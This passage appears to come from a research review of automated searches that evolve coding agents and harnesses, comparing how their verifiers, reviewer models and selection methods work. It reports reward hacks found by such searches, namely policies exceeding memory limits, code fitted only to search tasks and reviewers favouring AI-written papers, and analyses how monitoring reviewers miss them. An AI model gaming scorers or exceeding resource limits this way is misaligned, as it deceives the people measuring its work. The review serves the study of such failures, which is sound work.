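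Yu and colleagues instead have a language model review each candidate. The model reads the changes from parent to child and the diagnosis behind them, then estimates the risk that the new code fits only the search tasks. The system rejects the child if the risk is above a threshold. It withholds the parent's failure records from the model, which could use them to justify almost any edit as a response to a real problem.

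They also designed a careful test of this reviewer. It starts with five real candidates and adds one known fault at a time, so that the reviewer's judgements of each candidate with and without the fault can be compared. The 11 faults range from obvious to subtle:

- a branch that runs only for listed task names
- a retry limit tuned to the search set
- advice that is true only of the search set's mix of crashes

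Four other edits look suspicious but are general. One adds a tool that builds and runs the code through an interface specific to the benchmark. A reviewer that rejected this edit would block one of the most useful changes in the study. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer works. RRSI's critic provides little evidence either, since it found no task-specific code to reject in the coding search.

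A long search also gives a reviewer many chances to make a mistake. If it misses each reward hack with probability $m$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ hacks gets through is

$$1 - (1-m)^k.$$

A reviewer that misses 10% of hacks has an 88% chance of letting at least one of 20 through, if its misses are independent. A single hack with a perfect score is enough to block every later honest candidate. Repeated attempts at the same trick aren't independent, so a reviewer that doesn't recognise the trick may miss it every time.

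A reviewer that wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate candidates would also discard about 50 out of 1,000, perhaps including the best. Reviewing only candidates that would take the lead means fewer wrong rejections and more time for each review. This approach would have worked for the cache policies, since a score equal to the uncompressed model's was suspicious in itself. But a modest false gain wouldn't look suspicious, and hacks that never take the lead could remain in the archive and become parents.

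### Searches that found real improvements

The same methods can also produce real improvements. The best cache policy in the study by Poudel and colleagues evolved on one model with texts of about 4,000 tokens. With the same settings, it beat every rival tested at the three highest compression levels, on two models and at two text lengths. A policy that kept more tokens than its budget allowed could also have done this, but the evolved policy's score fell as the budget shrank, as expected if it stayed within the budget.

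That search lasted only 25 iterations and added about 0.2 points to a starting policy that people had already improved. Two of the five 500-iteration searches from an earlier starting program found the missing-slice hack. If every iteration had the same chance of finding it, a 25-iteration search would find it about 2.5% of the time and a 1,500-iteration search about 78% of the time. These figures are very rough because the searches used different settings, but they suggest that finding no hack in a short search is weak evidence that a longer one would find none. The hack was also worth more than 4 points, so selection would strongly favour it over a legitimate gain of 0.2 once it appeared.

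The main method in *Harmony Harness* provides better evidence that a long search can avoid the problem. Its harness produced code that was both functional and secure on 86.7% of new tasks with familiar crashes and 66.7% of those with unfamiliar crashes, compared with 50.0% and 36.7% for the starting harness. The researchers didn't find the hardcoded crash types they had seen in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. They credit an operator that looks for benchmark-specific code and rewrites it in general terms or moves it to a separate part of the harness.

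The test of this operator weakly supports that explanation. It used only six tasks from the search set, and the operator helped solve one more task in each of two comparisons. The held-out results rely on the same kind of exploit check as the search, so they could count some insecure code as secure.

A test on CWEval, a benchmark with its own security checks, partly addresses this concern. A harness evolved on BaxBench, a set of web-application tasks, raised the share of functional and secure solutions on CWEval from 73.1% to 87.4%. The 73.1% baseline came from a model that answered in one attempt, so additional work on each task may explain some of the gain.

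This success may not extend to other kinds of task. Secure-code tasks have two checks that run the program, and it is hard to satisfy both by accident. A search with a single score from a language-model judge has less protection. The benchmark-specific code in this study was also easy to recognise because it named crash types or file formats. An agent that had adapted to the writing style a judge scores highly might contain nothing so easy to spot.

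### How exposed each verifier is

Game rules, hidden tests and validation accuracy are vulnerable to different defects. The table gives rough judgements, not measured rates.

| Defect | Game rules | Hidden tests | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked fault in the output | Low for legality, high for quality of play | High wherever tests are missing | Low for simple labels, high if the task has other constraints |
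| Program fits only the search tasks | Low if positions vary | High with few, similar tasks | Lower with many hidden labels |
| Candidate supplies the evidence | Low, since the engine keeps the board | Low for the score, higher for the agent's own decisions | High if the candidate reports its own score |
| Candidate can alter the scorer | Depends on isolation | Depends on isolation | Depends on isolation |

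A game engine has the advantage of accepting only a narrow kind of output. A chess move is a short piece of text that the engine applies to its own copy of the board, so an agent gains nothing by claiming that a move was legal.

Tests have to check much more varied output, and hiding them doesn't stop a candidate from exploiting behaviour that no test covers. Detailed error messages can reveal much of what the hidden tests check, so showing those messages to the search's proposer removes part of the protection that hiding the tests provides.

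Validation accuracy is hard to fake when the output is one label per example and the true labels are hidden, as in AIRA2. The scorer can check that there is exactly one prediction for each example and calculate the accuracy itself. This is not enough when the task also limits resources. The cache policies' accuracy was real, but they achieved it by using more memory than the task allowed. The same could happen with limits on time, money or model calls, so the verifier has to measure every resource that a candidate could use to increase its accuracy.

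## Fixed, changing or absent scores

Most searches build new candidates from those with the highest scores. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, Zhang and colleagues favour parents with high benchmark scores. But even an accurate score only measures how well an agent does the task, and choosing parents well also requires predicting how good their modified copies will be.

Four recent systems for evolving coding agents select agents in different ways. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its descendants' scores, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its verifier during the search. SIFT combines scores with a language model's comparisons of the candidates' code, while ELITE uses no task scores.

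### Scores of descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, borrow the word *clade* from biology for an agent together with all its descendants. They estimate an agent's promise by the success rate of its whole clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{S_C(a)}{S_C(a) + F_C(a)}$$

Here $S_C(a)$ and $F_C(a)$ are the numbers of successful and failed runs by all agents in the clade of agent $a$. CMP stands for clade metaproductivity.

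Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks, but each of its three modified copies solves only 5 of 20. Agent B solves 8 of 20, and each of its three modified copies solves 11 of 20. A's own score is higher, at 60% against 40%. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates B above A because it compares their clades, which include each agent and its modified copies. A's clade has 27 successes in 80 runs, or 34%, while B's has 41, or 51%. Each of B's copies also counts as its own clade, with a rate of 55%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine will very likely modify B or one of those copies next.

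After $N$ runs, the search creates a new agent if $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents it already has. Otherwise it gives an existing agent one more task. A budget of 800 runs therefore allows about 55 agents, with about 15 runs each on average, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every working agent 60 runs.

To pick a parent, the search uses Thompson sampling, as AutoHarness does. Each agent's distribution is

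$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + S_C),\; \tau(1 + F_C)\big).$$

The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it is 2 halfway through the search and 10 when a tenth of the budget remains. As it rises, the draws stay closer to the measured rates and the search explores less. The search chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses each agent's own results.

Wang and colleagues want to estimate the expected score of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends. They prove that a search using the exact value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine under some strong assumptions, including that proofs use no resources and every modification uses the same amount. Their proof doesn't cover the estimate, which averages over the clade. High-scoring agents get more runs, so they count for more in this average, but a clade with one excellent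 agent and many broken ones can still rank low.

To test the estimate, the researchers took finished searches, found the best score among each agent's descendants, and measured how well each method's estimate correlated with that score. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier system that always modifies its best agent so far, use the agent's own score as their estimate. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the researchers left out the agent's own runs and the entire branch containing its best descendant, because the estimate would otherwise include some of the results it was meant to predict.

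| Estimate | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade's success rate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures count an estimate more if it rests on more runs.

An agent's own score is clearly a weak predictor of its descendants' performance. The advantage of the clade estimate is harder to measure, because each row comes from a different search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also keeps adding agents to clades with high estimates, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how the search chooses which clades to expand. The estimate is also informative only once an agent has descendants, so it can't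 help with the first decision to build on a new agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gains in final performance were modest. With 800 runs per search, it reached 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine (a difference of two tasks) and 50.0% for SICA. On Polyglot it reached 30.5%, against 27.1% and 25.4% respectively. The reduction in computation is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench Verified, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Much of this reduction probably comes from testing and modifying agents in parallel.

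A longer search used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 runs, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from SWE-bench, leaving out the 93 tasks that were also in the search set. The score on the other 207 rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so much of the gain carried over. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same model. The abstract's claim of human-level performance is based on a comparison of the evolved agent using GPT-5 with SWE-agent using Claude 4 Sonnet. The evolved agent solved one more task, scoring 48.8% to SWE-agent's 48.3%.

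### A verifier that changes

Clade scores still come from a fixed set of tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clade-based choice of parents but lets part of the verifier evolve too. It is named after a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

Each candidate is a program with several agents, for example one that writes code and one that reviews it. In each *epoch* of the search, a single frozen reviewer judges every coder's work. Meanwhile, the search tests new reviewers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples that people or tests have already judged. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best record on the anchor takes over, but the current one stays if there is a tie.

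The record is a cautious estimate of how often a reviewer is right. It is a low percentile of the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$, where $S$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong judgements the reviewer has made. This makes a reviewer less likely to win through a short lucky streak. At the 5th percentile, a reviewer that was right 8 times out of 10 gets 0.53, while one that was right 70 times out of 100 gets 0.62.

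Old verdicts become misleading when the reviewer changes. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 12 of 20 patches from one coder, and a stricter new reviewer accepts 8 of 20 from another. The first coder has the higher acceptance rate but may be the worse coder. The system therefore labels every result with the evaluators that influenced it and deletes those that depended on a replaced evaluator. It keeps results from ordinary tests, along with the agents and their outputs.

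The new reviewer then judges old outputs only when the search needs them, so the coders don't have to repeat their work. The epochs also get longer, which limits the cost. If each checkpoint comes after $\rho$ times as many evaluations as the one before, a search with $B$ evaluations repeats at most

$$\frac{\rho B}{\rho - 1}$$

judgements. With 1,000 evaluations and epochs that end at doubling intervals, the limit is 2,000. Judging everything again after every evaluation would take about 500,000.

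In coding, the reviewer supplements the tests. Iacob and colleagues compared their Red Queen Gödel Machine with HGM-H, a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with fixed evaluators, on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. Both used GPT-6 Astra with little reasoning. The best coder from the Red Queen Gödel Machine passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, and the best from HGM-H passed 75.0%. The evolved coders' reported scores all match whole numbers of tasks out of 28, which would make the lead two tasks. On Polyglot, the Red Queen Gödel Machine scored 71.7% to HGM-H's 69.9% and used fewer tokens.

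HGM-H had no reviewer in its coding searches, so these comparisons combine the effect of having a reviewer with the effect of replacing it. The gain could come from having any reviewer rather than from replacing it. A search with one fixed reviewer would separate the two effects.

### Anchors for papers and proofs

Iacob and colleagues use records of human judgment to anchor their reviewers and graders, because there is no pass-or-fail test for a newly written scientific paper. They anchor reviewers to accept and reject decisions on existing papers, and graders of mathematical proofs to human grades of olympiad solutions. The writers have no such anchor, so their scores are comparable only within one epoch. To compare writers from different epochs, the researchers later used a panel of fixed reviewers.

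A panel of four automatic reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of papers by the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for HGM-H's writer. The search that produced the best writer used about five times as many tokens as HGM-H, but an earlier writer from the same search reached 38.8% with nearly the same token use as HGM-H. One of the reviewers came from the Red Queen Gödel Machine itself, but it didn't create the lead, since the averages without it are about 44% and 26%.

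The acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, though. One panel member accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86% of the same papers, and no human read any of them.

In proof writing, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a prover designed by people. The panel again included a grader from the same system. Without that grader, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed prover 4.08. The human-designed prover earned full marks more often even with that grader included.

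An anchor can only show that a reviewer judges the anchor's examples well. Evolved papers may differ from those examples in ways that mislead the reviewer, and the search will favour such papers. This happened with the fixed-search reviewer, which accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The researchers responded by collecting the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them.

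The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the evolved ones. It still judged 80% of the human papers correctly, although people had accepted half of them. Equal acceptance rates would be correct only if the two groups of papers were equally good, and nobody checked that. The reward is based on the assumption that every AI-written paper in the collection deserved rejection. The anchor limits how far a reviewer can drift, but human judgements of some of the evolved papers would support it better.

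A search can also change its tasks instead of its evaluator. In another experiment, the candidates wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. One version of the search always used walking on open ground, while the other added an obstacle that grew over time. Both were finally tested on jumping. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without it. The average score was 0.365 with the obstacle and 0.306 without it. Five searches of each kind are too few to rule out chance.

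### Comparison by a model

Reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine judge an agent's work, so the agent must produce some first. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), a language model judges the agent's own code instead. The system, SIFT, gives the model the complete source files of two agents and has it pick the better one. The model does not see the benchmark tasks or any results.

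SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones. It combines the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent a strength $\theta$ such that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

An agent with twice the strength of another should therefore win two comparisons out of three. SIFT then picks parents with probability proportional to

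$$\exp\big(-\alpha r_b - \beta r_a - \eta \ln(1 + v)\big)$$

where $r_b$ is the agent's rank by strength, $r_a$ is its rank by benchmark accuracy and $v$ is how often the search has already modified it. The other letters are adjustable weights.

The judge saves waiting time. A new agent must pass a short trial on four tasks before it joins a queue for a 50-task evaluation. While it waits, its parent's accuracy serves as its score, and the search can modify it if the judge ranks it highly. Ten comparisons by the judge cost about $0.44, while evaluating one agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs $6.

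On the full Polyglot benchmark, SIFT raised the score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 35.1%. Three more searches scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, and a search without the judge reached 29.8%. With the smaller Qwen3 model and a judge from the same family, SIFT scored 31.1% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5%, a difference of one or two tasks. All these scores include the 50 tasks that guided the search.

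The judge made more difference on Terminal-Bench. Fu and colleagues ran one search with it and one without, then ran the chosen agents three times on all 89 tasks.

| Agent | Score on the 50 search tasks | Average on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 28% | 29.2% |
| Judge's favourite | 36% | 36.7% |
| Highest score, same search | 38% | 28.1% |
| Highest score, search without the judge | 38% | 29.2% |

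Choosing by score brought no improvement. The agent with the highest score in the judged search had a new checking tool that was switched off by default. Its command line also restarted on every call, although it was described as keeping its state. The judge found both faults by reading the code. The agent the judge preferred had a command line that did keep its state, with time limits and shorter output.

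Across 20 agents that Fu and colleagues evaluated in full, the judge's ranking correlated at 0.72 with the benchmark ranking. A weaker judge reached 0.71, but it ordered its own top five no better than chance. In a separate test on Polyglot, the correlation was 0.68 when the judge read complete files and 0.40 when it read only the changes.

These correlations show that the judge can identify a good agent, but not that it can identify one that will produce good children, which is the problem the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses. Fu and colleagues describe one case in which the judge favoured an agent with a middling score and a child of that agent became the best in the search, but this could easily be luck.

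### No task score

SIFT still uses benchmark scores for half of its ranking. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes them from the search completely. Its system, ELITE, starts from the same simple coding agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine and runs for ten generations, each with an explore step and an integrate step.

In the explore step, a language model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It writes seven proposals, each naming a specific weakness, a way to fix it and the conditions under which the fix is complete. The agent then implements each proposal in a separate, fresh copy of the same parent, producing seven children that each differ from the parent in one respect.

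Every child must pass an exploration gate, a set of ordinary Python checks. The child must contain a change, and only to permitted files. The code must compile, the agent's modules and tools must load, and any new software it needs must be installable.

In the integrate step, the agent reads summaries of all the valid children and the full changes of one to three of them. It decides which changes work together, which overlap or conflict, and which are unfinished or too complicated. Then it rewrites the useful ones in the parent as a single design. In one generation, one child made the command line report whether a command failed, and another stopped it from freezing on long output. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test command together with its error code, which neither child could do.

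The new agent then goes through an acceptance gate, which repeats the structural checks and runs the agent in a few prepared situations. These runs test whether each tool call gets an answer, the messages come in the right order and the run stops within its limits. If the agent fails, it is discarded and its parent stays for the next generation. Like the legality check in AutoHarness, both gates test whether a program is valid but don't measure how good it is.

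Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all three. Both machines used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. Ren and colleagues also tried several variants of ELITE.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Average | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 62.7% | – |
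| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 70.9% | 3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 72.8% | 3 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.1% | 3 |
| Child with the highest score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 74.6% | 1 |
| Child preferred in pairwise comparisons | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 67.7% | 1 |
| One child per generation | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 1 |
| Seven proposals written as one change | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 1 |
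| ELITE without gates | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 52.0% | 3 |

ELITE needed no benchmark runs during its search, while the methods it was compared with used about 800 each. It cost about $8, compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

### Why ELITE's gains carried over

The first column favors the score-guided systems because it reports their results on the same 60 tasks that guided them, while those tasks were new to ELITE. A fairer comparison would use other SWE-bench Pro tasks, and ELITE might well have outscored the other systems on those.

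The other two benchmarks were new to all the systems, and ELITE led on both. On SWE-bench Verified, its three searches scored 72%, 74% and 74%, while its rivals' six searches scored between 62% and 68%, so luck in a single search can't explain the lead. But all nine agents ran on the same 50 tasks, which come from only two projects, Django and Sphinx, so the lead may not carry over to other software. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE trailed both rivals on SWE-bench Pro and led by 2.7 points on SWE-bench Verified.

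RRSI showed a similar pattern, gaining less than its rivals on the search tasks and more elsewhere. The pattern seems to contradict the Huxley-Gödel Machine's own paper, where gains carried over from one benchmark to another. But that search used 500 tasks instead of 60, and the new tasks were more like the search tasks because SWE-bench Lite comes from the same collection as SWE-bench Verified.

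The variant that picked the highest-scoring child is the best test of whether scores cause overfitting and leaving them out prevents it. It used the same proposals as ELITE and also produced seven separate children, but each generation it ran all seven on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the winner. It did better than ELITE on SWE-bench Pro and worse on the other two benchmarks, as expected if scores cause overfitting.

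The ELITE variant that brought scores back still reached 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 6.7 points above the Darwin Gödel Machine. It therefore kept about two-thirds of ELITE's 10-point lead there, and that part of the lead probably came from better proposals. On Polyglot it kept none of the lead. The variant also dropped the integrate step, so its losses could come from that change instead of the scores. It ran only once, on benchmarks where one task is worth two points.

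The variant with pairwise comparisons, modelled on SIFT but without its benchmark scores, did nearly as well as ELITE on the two SWE-bench sets but fell to 46.0% on Polyglot, 18 points below the starting agent. The judge may have accepted a change that hurts performance on small exercises in several languages, which a few benchmark runs would have revealed.

### What a gate can't detect

Without its gates, ELITE averaged 52.0%, compared with 62.7% for the agent it started from. ELITE keeps no archive, so once the search accepts a bad descendant, every later generation builds on it. The paper reports only the average of three searches, which could come from three mediocre agents or from two normal agents and one that hardly worked. In the second case, the gates would protect against a rare, severe failure rather than steadily improve the agents.

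It is also unclear which gate matters more, because Ren and colleagues removed both together. In the search they describe in detail, the exploration gate rejected 7 of 48 children. Six of these rejections were false alarms from a type check, and the seventh was for changing a file that the child wasn't allowed to touch. The acceptance gate rejected 2 of 7 combined agents, one for mixing up the order of tool messages and one for exceeding the limit on calls. This suggests that the acceptance gate matters more, at least in that search.

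Neither gate detects when a working agent has become worse. One of the seven children in the first accepted generation solved only 3.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the others solved at least 76.7%. The exploration gate missed that child's problem, since its only rejections were false alarms and a forbidden file. Integration avoided the damage that time, and the combined agent scored 81.7%, but two of the four later updates passed the acceptance gate and lowered the score.

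The first update also brought most of the improvement, raising the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The rest of the search raised it only to 86.7%. The starting agent had obvious flaws, such as an editor that could only overwrite whole files, and a language model can find such flaws by reading the code. Later improvements may depend on how the agent behaves on real tasks, which is harder to predict from its code.

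A test with a stronger starting agent gives some reason for optimism. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. This was again a single search, and the gains on Verified and Polyglot amount to four and three tasks.

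A search could check for declines and still keep most of ELITE's reduction in runs. Running each of the five accepted updates on 60 separate tasks would take 300 runs, compared with about 800 for the score-guided searches. Sixty tasks would be enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a small loss. If the search used the results only to reject updates, it would receive at most five yes-or-no answers about those tasks, so it would have little opportunity to overfit to them.
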